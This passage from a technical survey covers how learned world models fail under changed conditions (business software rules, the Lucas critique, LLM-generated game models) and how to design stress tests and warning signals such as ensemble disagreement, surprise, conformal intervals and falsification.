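CASSANDRA needs a written description of the business and a list of which quantities are random. In the coffee shop, the planner used the true simulator for the deterministic part, so that test didn't evaluate the generated code. Missing documentation can make such code much harder to write. For example, the theme park's manual omits the exact formula by which duplicate rides reduce excitement, and an adapted version of WorldCoder couldn't infer it from the data.

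### Reading the rules of business software

A company's software may come with rules that its own staff have added. Setting a support ticket to top priority might assign it to a team, start a timer, send a notification and create a second record, which can set off further rules. Another company with the same software may have different rules, and either can change them at any time. Nair, Bechard and colleagues (2026), in *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?*, a paper at the ICML conference, write this as

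next state ~ P(next state | state, action, c)

where c is the configuration, the full set of rules in force. A model trained on one company's records learns the effects of that company's c. But c is stored in the system as readable text, so an agent can look it up instead.

To compare the two approaches, Nair and colleagues created 64 artificial companies on ServiceNow, a widely used business platform, and recorded 27,243 actions with their effects. They trained three language models on such records, then tested them on CascadeBench, a set of systems with unfamiliar tables and rules. Each test action triggers three to seven rules. The platform executed every action, and its log supplied the correct answers.

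The score is the number of correctly predicted changes divided by the number of distinct changes that appear in the prediction, the log or both. If a model predicts four changes and three of them are among the six that occur, the score is 3/7, or 43%. The next table compares models that had the relevant rules in the prompt, had to find them by querying the system, or had no rules.

| Model | Rules supplied | Rules looked up | No rules |
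|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 41.8% | 32.1% | 9.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.5% | 32.0% | 10.9% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B, trained on records | 50.9% | 21.5% | 10.6% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B, trained on records | 40.5% | 28.8% | 9.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B, trained on records | 41.3% | 12.5% | 12.2% |

Without access to the rules, models trained on other companies' records did about as well as general models that lacked this training. Looking up the rules roughly tripled the general models' scores.

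The drop was much larger on CascadeBench, where the trained Gemma model scored about 41%, compared with 91.6% on data like its training data. Qwen-3.6 fell from 82.0% to about 40%. Both models had the rules in the prompt each time, so missing rules can't explain the fall. The models may have applied patterns learned from the old systems instead of the rules they were given, or CascadeBench may be harder. Before the extra training, they scored 38% and 39% on CascadeBench, so the training barely changed their scores there.

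The conference abstract of *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?* describes the agents that look up rules as robust to changes in the system. That is plausible, because they have no learned knowledge of an old configuration to go out of date. But there are no scores for the same agent before and after a change. A score of 32% is also poor for anyone who needs to know what an action will do, though newer models may do better.

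Even with every rule in the prompt, the models made systematic mistakes in working out the rules' consequences. They often missed new records that a rule created, or predicted a change to one record when the rule changed several. In two cases the researchers examined closely, the models found 75–85% of the effects of the first rules in a chain but only 4–11% of the effects of late ones.

Looking up rules also requires permission to read them and a model that can search reliably, and Gemma gained almost nothing from searching. Some outcomes depend on the order in which the platform runs conflicting rules, which the configuration doesn't fully show. A company with a test copy of its system could avoid many of these problems by running the action there first, which is how Nair and colleagues got their correct answers.

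### The Lucas critique

Nobody can look up how millions of households will respond to a new economic policy. In what is now called the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a relation fitted to data from one policy can fail under another, because people's behavior depends on what they expect the government to do.

Suppose the government spends an extra $100 per household this quarter and raises taxes to pay for it. In each later quarter, a fraction ρ of the previous quarter's extra spending and tax remains. A household values a dollar next quarter at 99 cents today and spreads the cost evenly over all future quarters. In today's money, its total tax bill is

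100 × (1 + 0.99ρ + (0.99ρ)² + …) = 100/(1 − 0.99ρ)

and it cuts its consumption by 1% of that amount each quarter. With ρ = 0.9, the bill is $917 and the household cuts its consumption by about $9. If the government adopts a new rule with ρ = 0.97, the bill is $2,519 and the cut is about $25. A model fitted to data from the first policy would still predict $9.

The household makes its decision in the same way under both policies. An economist who knows how it decides can put the new ρ into the formula and get the right answer. But data from the first policy can't show how it decides. A household that always cuts its consumption by 9% of the extra government spending, out of habit, would have produced the same data, and it would still cut only $9 under the new policy. The economist's advantage therefore depends on having a correct theory of how households decide.

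### An economic benchmark that assumes its theory

Xu (2026), in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, tested learned models on DSGE-Gym, a benchmark of eight simulated economies. Each economy is a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, a set of equations for how households, firms and governments respond to random shocks and to each other. The learned models predicted the next quarter from the present state and the coming shocks, so the task involved no hidden state or chance.

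Some models were trained only on data from ordinary conditions under one policy. Others were trained on the same amount of data, but from simulations that also included extreme shocks and different policies. The table gives results for the simplest economy, where the new policy raises government spending and makes changes in that spending last longer. An error of 1 equals one standard deviation of the variables under ordinary conditions.

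| Model | Extreme shocks, ordinary training | Extreme shocks, wide training | New policy, ordinary training | New policy, wide training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Simple neural network | 0.38 | 0.39 | 1.18 | 0.06 |
| Transformer | 3.82 | 1.50 | 2.91 | 0.30 |

Under ordinary conditions, the errors were at most about 0.08. Xu attributes the failures under a new policy to the Lucas critique. According to Xu, wide training succeeded because the DSGE model can generate data that no real history contains.

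However, the new policy also moves the economy far from its old conditions. With the benchmark's settings, government spending normally varies around its average with a standard deviation of about 2.3%, and the new policy raises that average by 25%, a shift of almost ten standard deviations. Many learned models would fail after such a shift even if nobody changed their behavior. In three other economies, where the new policy kept conditions close to the old ones, the errors after ordinary training were only about 0.16 to 0.28. Changing how long spending lasts, but not its average, would be a better test of the critique.

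The benchmark clearly favors the model class that generated it. Its correct answers come from a DSGE model, so that model has no error by definition. The wide training data come from the same equations and cover the policies in the test, so the learned models no longer have to extrapolate. Xu acknowledges both points and notes that the study lacks a comparison with varied data from another source. Without that comparison, the study can't show whether economic theory helped or whether any equally varied data would have worked as well.

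One of Xu's results suggests that accuracy depends heavily on having the right equations. A linear approximation of the true DSGE model, with the right theory and parameters, had an error of about 0.80 under extreme shocks, compared with 0.37 for the simple neural network, which had no economics built in. Real economies probably differ from any DSGE model by more than this approximation did from the true one. Generating the training data from one theory and the test data from another would show whether the benefit persists despite such differences.

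### Programs that run but describe the wrong game

Language models can now produce explicit rules easily, so it matters how often those rules are right. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to turn descriptions of nine simple games into formal models with players, states, actions and probabilities. They ran each language model three times on every game, for 135 attempts in total.

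The researchers checked that each result ran and was consistent, for example that its probabilities added up to 1. All but one of the 135 passed. They then compared the structure of the 134 valid models with a reference they had written, ignoring differences in names and following each game for up to three moves. Only 28 models matched exactly. The average agreement was 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the median was 0.18.

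Most errors on these games came from adding structure. Claude Opus 5 produced 27 valid models, but only one matched its reference. In a bidding game with two bid levels, it invented more levels, although the instructions ruled that out, and its model grew to 101 states. In more open-ended situations, such as sharing scarce resources, most of the language models instead left out expected structure.

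Some of the mismatches may be harmless, since a model that splits one state into two equivalent ones scores lower but makes the same predictions. The researchers didn't measure how the mismatches affected planning. They also gave the language models only descriptions, with no recordings to check the rules against. PoE-World and G-Sim have recordings, which can expose a wrong rule if they include the situation it covers.

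The extra bids are a more serious mistake, because they give the players options that the real game doesn't have, and a planner could choose one. The first check couldn't have detected them, since a game with extra bid levels is just as consistent as the original. An automated checklist of what each game should contain also missed them and passed all 135 models.

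## Designing a stress test and reading the warning signs

When a learned model fails in unfamiliar conditions, its score alone rarely shows why. The model may have lacked information, misread its input, learned the wrong rule or had no way to represent chance. A good stress test rules out some of these explanations. Conditions can also change after the test, so anyone who relies on a model needs warning signs they can check before they know the right answer.

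### Changing one thing at a time

*stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that lets researchers alter one property of a simulated task, such as an object's color, size or friction. The platform sets the property at the start of an episode and keeps it fixed throughout. The table gives some of the paper's success rates on Push-T for LeWM, DINO-WM and PLDM, another model that predicts latent vectors.

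| Test conditions | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts and goals from expert recordings | 94% | 78% | 92% |
| Starts and goals from random actions | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20% |
| Random actions, new background color | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Random actions, new robot color | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Random actions, new robot shape | 26% | 52% | 18% |

The drop from 94% to 6% comes partly from the switch to random actions, so comparing the two scores overstates the effect of the background. PLDM mostly failed when the robot changed color but did as well as before when it changed shape, and an average over all the changes would hide that difference. "New background color" is also too broad a category, because LeWM coped with green backgrounds but failed on most others. The scores for single changes are all multiples of 2%, which suggests that each comes from 50 episodes, too few to distinguish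 18% from 20%.

A new background tests perception because it doesn't change the physics, but a larger robot changes both the image and the point where the robot touches the block. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) separates two similar causes of error, unfamiliar coordinates and a changed mechanism, by scoring position and dynamics separately. Rotating a simulated room, which gave one model unfamiliar coordinates, raised its position error 4.1-fold and its dynamics error 2.1-fold. Changing the mechanism while keeping the coordinates familiar raised dynamics error 2.4- to 6.4-fold and left position error about the same or lower.

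### Measuring the distance from the data

A test should also report how unfamiliar its conditions are. *ATLAS* (Fang, Yao and Cheng, 2026) measures the average distance from each test state to its 50 nearest neighbors among 50,000 training states, with every coordinate on the same scale. It then averages this distance along the expert's path in each episode and labels the half of the episodes with the highest averages out-of-distribution. The table gives success rates in TwoRoom, where an agent must pass through an opening between two rooms. The ATLAS model is LeWM with a different training objective.

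| Model | Nearer half | Farther half |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 87.0% | 61.0% |
| LeWM | 74.8% | 41.2% |
| PLDM | 85.6% | 72.4% |
| DINO-WM | 97.8% | 98.2% |

"Out-of-distribution" is too strong a label because these episodes weren't held out from training, and splitting at the median puts half of them in the far group however familiar they are. "Less familiar" would be more accurate. The farther episodes might also be harder, but DINO-WM's steady success suggests that they aren't hard for every model. DINO-WM's image encoder had trained on about 142 million outside images.

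Averaging distance along the path can hide a single unfamiliar state. A path of 25 states, with 24 at a distance of 0.1 and one at 2.0, averages 0.18. By this measure it is more familiar than a path with every state at 0.2, although a planner may fail at the one unfamiliar state. The measure also does not include actions, so it would not detect the unfamiliar combinations of states and actions that Nam and colleagues estimated separately for their robot tasks.

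### Long forecasts and simple baselines

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) compared two ways of training a simulator of a four-legged robot. One version learned to predict each step from the true previous states, and the other learned from its own predictions, in rollouts of eight steps. On held-out recordings, the first version's error was 10% lower than the second's one step ahead, but twice as high at 100 steps (two seconds) and five times as high at 368, so anyone who tested only one step ahead would have chosen the version that was less accurate over longer rollouts.

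By step 29, the version trained on true states was doing worse than a forecast of no change. Both versions also did worse than assuming that the robot kept its last measured velocity. Over two seconds, that assumption gave an error of 0.45 meters, while the two versions misplaced the robot by 0.84 and 0.51 meters.

Timing mistakes in the test can look like a model's failure. The published evaluation code fed each command to the model one step late, which raised the one-step error by 55%. Overlapping recordings can also make a small test look large. Singh's ten episodes contained only 20 separate stretches long enough for the full forecast, and an early result that relied on overlapping stretches did not hold up in a recount.

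Better forecasts don't guarantee better decisions either. Singh trained 18 copies of the published simulator a little further on data from another physics model. All 18 predicted that model's motion better than the original did, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced walking policies that failed. Maes and colleagues found that prediction errors for successful and failed plans on Push-T largely overlapped. They conclude that unfamiliar inputs, rather than the size of the prediction error, are the main cause of failure. The overlap doesn't establish that, because a small error about where the robot touches the block can ruin a plan, while a large error elsewhere may do no harm.

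### Locating the fault

Giving a model the true state removes perception from the test, as it did for the robots that had to avoid a block. With a model that accepts only images, researchers can check its internal numbers instead. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, does this in three stages:

1. Can a simple decoder read the relevant quantity from the model's encoding of a real observation?
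2. After a real action, can the same decoder detect the action's effect in the encoding of the real outcome?
3. Does the effect that the model predicts match the real one?

A bad result at the third stage points to the transition only if the model passes the first two. Vakalis tested three copies of LeWM on a simulated running robot, looking at how different motor pushes affected its speed five steps later. The decoder explained 58–61% of the variation in current speed. For the real effects of the pushes, R² was only 0.13 to 0.20, so the model only narrowly passed the second stage. For the effects LeWM predicted, R² was between −6.3 and −3.4, far worse than predicting no effect. The information was present at the start, but the predicted transition distorted it.

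A general measure of error would have missed this because LeWM's latent vectors changed in nearly the right direction overall (cosine 0.85 to 0.89). But the part of the change that represented speed was nearly unrelated to the real effect and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large.

### A lead-time test for the beer game

Holt and colleagues tested G-Sim on longer lead times by changing a number in its code, but they gave no scores for other models. A more informative test would be to train every model on delays of 1, 2 and 3 days and test it on delays of 4, 5 and 6.

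Start with one shop and a supplier that never runs out. Customers buy 5 cases a day on average, following a Poisson distribution. To begin with, the shop also orders a Poisson number with an average of 5, whatever its stock. Counting backlog as negative stock,

stock tomorrow = stock today + order arriving tomorrow − demand tomorrow

Orders and demand follow the same distributions at every delay, so the daily changes in stock do too, and only the timing is new. Longer delays usually make orders swing more, so without this control a model might fail because the orders are unfamiliar rather than because of the delay.

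Every model receives the current delay as a number, plus the last 12 days of stock, demand and orders. In rollouts it also receives the orders that the shop will place. Every model must return random draws instead of one forecast. Each of these conditions makes the comparison fairer. A network can't be expected to account for the delay if only the code receives it, and a history shorter than six days would omit the order about to arrive. If a language model writes one of the simulators, its training will have covered what a delivery delay is, so the comparison should include a network with that knowledge built in. When the delay is d days, this network looks up the order placed d days ago.

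For forecasts one day ahead, the expected Wasserstein distance from the true distribution is easy to work out for a few simple forecasters.

| Forecaster | Average distance, in cases |
|---|---|
| The true simulator, 1,000 draws compared with another 1,000 | 0.12 |
| Right delivery, but always predicts average demand | 1.75 |
| Random demand, but always predicts an average delivery | 1.75 |
| Random demand, but uses an order from the wrong day | 2.5 |

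The first row is the noise floor. Even a perfect model won't score zero, because two sets of random draws differ a little. A score well below the floor would suggest leaked test data or a scoring mistake. The second row shows why random outputs are essential. A single forecast scores badly here, as it did for the hospital's arrivals, even if the network handles the delay perfectly. The third row is a baseline that ignores the order history, and a model that uses the wrong order scores worse than that.

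Rollouts reveal less here than they did for the walking robot. Suppose a model predicts as if the delay were three days when it is six. Ten days ahead, its forecast includes three orders that haven't arrived and omits three that have, and the same is true twenty days ahead. Its typical error (RMSE) at ten days is 8.9 cases, compared with an unavoidable 7.1 from random demand. One day ahead, the relative difference is larger, at 3.9 compared with 2.2. Reporting both horizons takes little extra work and avoids guessing which will expose the fault.

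Four variations on this first test help explain any failure. The first trains the same networks on all six delays. The second replaces the order history with the true pipeline, which lists each shipment and the days until it arrives. The third hides the delay, and the fourth lets the shop order according to its stock, as real players do.

| Result at delays of 4 to 6 days | Explanation it supports |
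|---|---|
| A network fails, but passes after training on all six delays | It can represent the rule, but short delays didn't teach it |
| It fails even after training on all six | The network, its training or the data format is at fault |
| It fails with the order history but passes with the list of shipments | It can't work out the hidden pipeline from the orders |
| It passes with the delay supplied but fails when the delay is hidden | It can't infer the delay from past deliveries |
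| It passes with random orders but fails when orders depend on stock | Unfamiliar orders or stock levels are the problem |
| Its average is right but its distribution is wrong | It represents chance badly |
| It is accurate for one day but not over a rollout | Its errors build up, or its own forecasts take it into unfamiliar states |
| Code passes, and so does a network with the lookup built in | Knowing how delays work helped, and writing it as code didn't matter |

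The places for 4, 5 and 6 days in the list of shipments are always empty in training, so a failure when they are filled could come from unfamiliar input. When the delay is hidden, orders have to vary, because a shop that orders 5 cases every day also receives 5 every day, and its delivery history can't show how long they took. Each network should also be trained several times from different random starts, and every test run should come from a separately simulated shop.

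### Disagreement between models

Suppose the shop uses a model trained only on three-day delays, and the supplier starts taking six days for new orders without telling anyone. Deliveries continue normally for three days, stop for three days and then resume. What would have warned the shop?

One common warning sign is disagreement within an ensemble, a group of models trained separately for the same task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the usual formula. With M models that predict f₁ to f_M and have an average of μ,

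disagreement = [(f₁ − μ)² + … + (f_M − μ)²]/M

Predictions of 8, 10 and 12 give a disagreement of about 2.7. Models trained on the same data should agree where the data constrain them and differ elsewhere. In the shop, though, every model has learned to use the order from three days back, so they all predict the same wrong delivery and the disagreement stays at zero.

In the system that Singh audited, disagreement among the five models ranked errors well at 100 steps, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But only 4.6% of outcomes were within one standard deviation of the forecast, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated forecast with normally distributed errors. Both results may be better than they would be on new data, because the system might have trained on the test recordings. The 4.6% figure is so low partly because the models share 89% of their parameters and all receive the group's average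 prediction as input at the next step. When each model continued from its own predictions instead, 33% of outcomes were within one standard deviation.

The ranking can also fail away from the training data, where a warning would be most useful. In a group of five models that Vakalis tested, disagreement had a rank correlation with error of 0.68 when the actions came from a trained policy, but only 0.03 when they were random.

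### Surprise

A model can also compare its belief about the state before and after an observation. If p is the probability of a state before the observation and q the probability afterward, Bayesian surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

surprise = sum over all states of q × ln(q/p)

If the freshly overhauled workshop machine makes a faulty part after one hour, the belief that it is worn rises from 10% to 53%, a surprise of 0.57. A good part lowers that belief to 5.5%, a surprise of 0.013.

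In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues use this measure to protect agents from faulty sensors. An agent with several sensors uses the combination that causes the least surprise. An agent with only one camera ignores any image that the model reconstructs unusually badly and relies on its own prediction instead. In simulated driving tests, where the threshold was five standard deviations above the normal error, this agent scored higher than the alternatives for every type of image corruption. With Cosmos, a video generator, a similar filter raised the average quality score from 0.755 to 0.810 when most of the input frames were corrupted.

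These tests corrupted the sensors without changing the world's dynamics, whereas in the shop the dynamics change and the stock count stays correct. For the first three days there is no surprise, because the old orders are still arriving, although every new order will be late. When the deliveries stop, the surprise is large, but an agent that responded by rejecting the stock count would discard a correct reading and keep a wrong model. High surprise alone can't be used to tell whether the reading or the model is wrong. A planner also gets no surprise signal from an imagined rollout, because the rollout contains no new observations.

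Singh tested a warning score that needs no observations and is based largely on whether the robot's predicted joint angles changed as its predicted joint speeds implied. The score detected bad steps no better than chance. Resetting the simulator to the true state when the score raised an alarm left about 10% more error than the same number of resets on a fixed schedule. Frequent measurement may be more useful than a clever alarm, and it also keeps errors in weather forecasts from building up for long.

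### Distance as an alarm

The nearest-neighbor distance from ATLAS can serve as an alarm during use, but how well it works depends on whether it is measured between true states or between the model's latent vectors. On Push-T, Fang and colleagues calculated the chance that a failed episode had a larger distance than a successful one. It was 88% with true states but only 44%, slightly worse than guessing, with the latent vectors that LeWM's planner uses. The new training objective raised the 44% to 75%.

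These numbers are based on distances measured in the last three steps of each episode. By then a failing robot may have reached a strange state because it failed, so the numbers are weak evidence that distance can give early warning. Vakalis found that distance predicted error less well than disagreement did for TD-MPC2 and LeWM. A fixed combination of the two also did slightly worse than disagreement alone.

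The shop's stock, demand and orders all look ordinary at first. The distance grows only when the stock falls to unusual levels, which may never happen if the shop keeps plenty of stock. A coverage check like Hansen and Wang's, if it relies on recorded variables, can also miss a change in something nobody records.

### Intervals from past errors

Conformal prediction turns a model's past errors into a range for its next forecast. The simplest version sets aside some data that the model didn't train on and records the size of the model's error on each case. With 99 errors and a target of 90%, the range is each new forecast plus or minus the 90th smallest error. For any model, this range will contain the outcome at least 90% of the time if the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to come in any order. That probability is an average over all cases, and it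 can be much lower in particular situations.

A new delay breaks the condition. Before the change, the shop's model predicts the right delivery and an average demand of 5, so its errors come only from random demand. With enough past errors, a 90% target gives a range of plus or minus 4 cases, which contains the outcome 96% of the time because cases are whole numbers. After the change, if the shop still orders at random, coverage falls to 46% on the three days without a delivery and then settles near 75%, while the stated figure stays at 90%. Adding new errors to the record would eventually widen the range, but only after several bad forecasts.

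Singh tested a related correction, which multiplies the ensemble's spread by a different factor at each forecast length. With factors fitted on nine episodes and tested on the tenth, coverage within one standard deviation came within 10 percentage points of the 68% target at all six lengths tested. At 100 steps, coverage within two standard deviations was 84%, below the 95% target. The episodes all involved the same kind of walking, so the test doesn't show how well the correction would work under new conditions.

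### Looking for trouble

Falsification actively searches for failures, whereas the other signals only register them when they occur. Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026), in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, search for inputs that make a system break a written requirement. They fit a neural ODE to data from a few experiments, turn it into a formula, and use the formula to find the input predicted to violate the requirement most. Then they try that input on the real system. The search ends if the system violates the requirement. Otherwise, the learned model was wrong about that input, and they add the new recording to its training data.

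Their test system was a simulated magnet that a neural network holds in the air. One of three requirements was that the magnet settle close to its target within two seconds of straying from it. The method found violations of this requirement and a looser version of it in all ten runs, within four rounds of the search. It found violations of the third requirement in only six runs. It missed them in the other four, although a violation exists, so an unsuccessful search is poor evidence of safety. The researchers also chose a system without discrete modes, and a shop that deals in whole cases and faces sudden shortages would be harder to test this way.

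A similar search can choose between rival models. In *ALDER* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent proposes equations, then runs experiments for which the equations predict different results. If none of the equations passes a check on held-out data, the method returns no model. In one simulated task, a robot used a tool to pull a cube. Under changed conditions, the normalized error was 1.296 without new experiments, 0.194 with randomly chosen ones and 0.161 with ones chosen because the equations disagreed. Running new experiments clearly helped, but the last two errors are too close, given their spread over five runs, to show that choosing the experiments carefully did.

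Comparing rival equations won't reveal a mistake they share, so Cao and colleagues also reward experiments unlike those already in the data. The shop could run such an experiment by placing a single order of 30 cases, far more than usual. A model built on three-day delays predicts a jump in stock on the third day. When the jump comes on the sixth, the shop learns that its model is wrong and that the delay is now six days. It has to pay to store the extra cases, and it has to repeat the experiment from time to time because the delay can change again.
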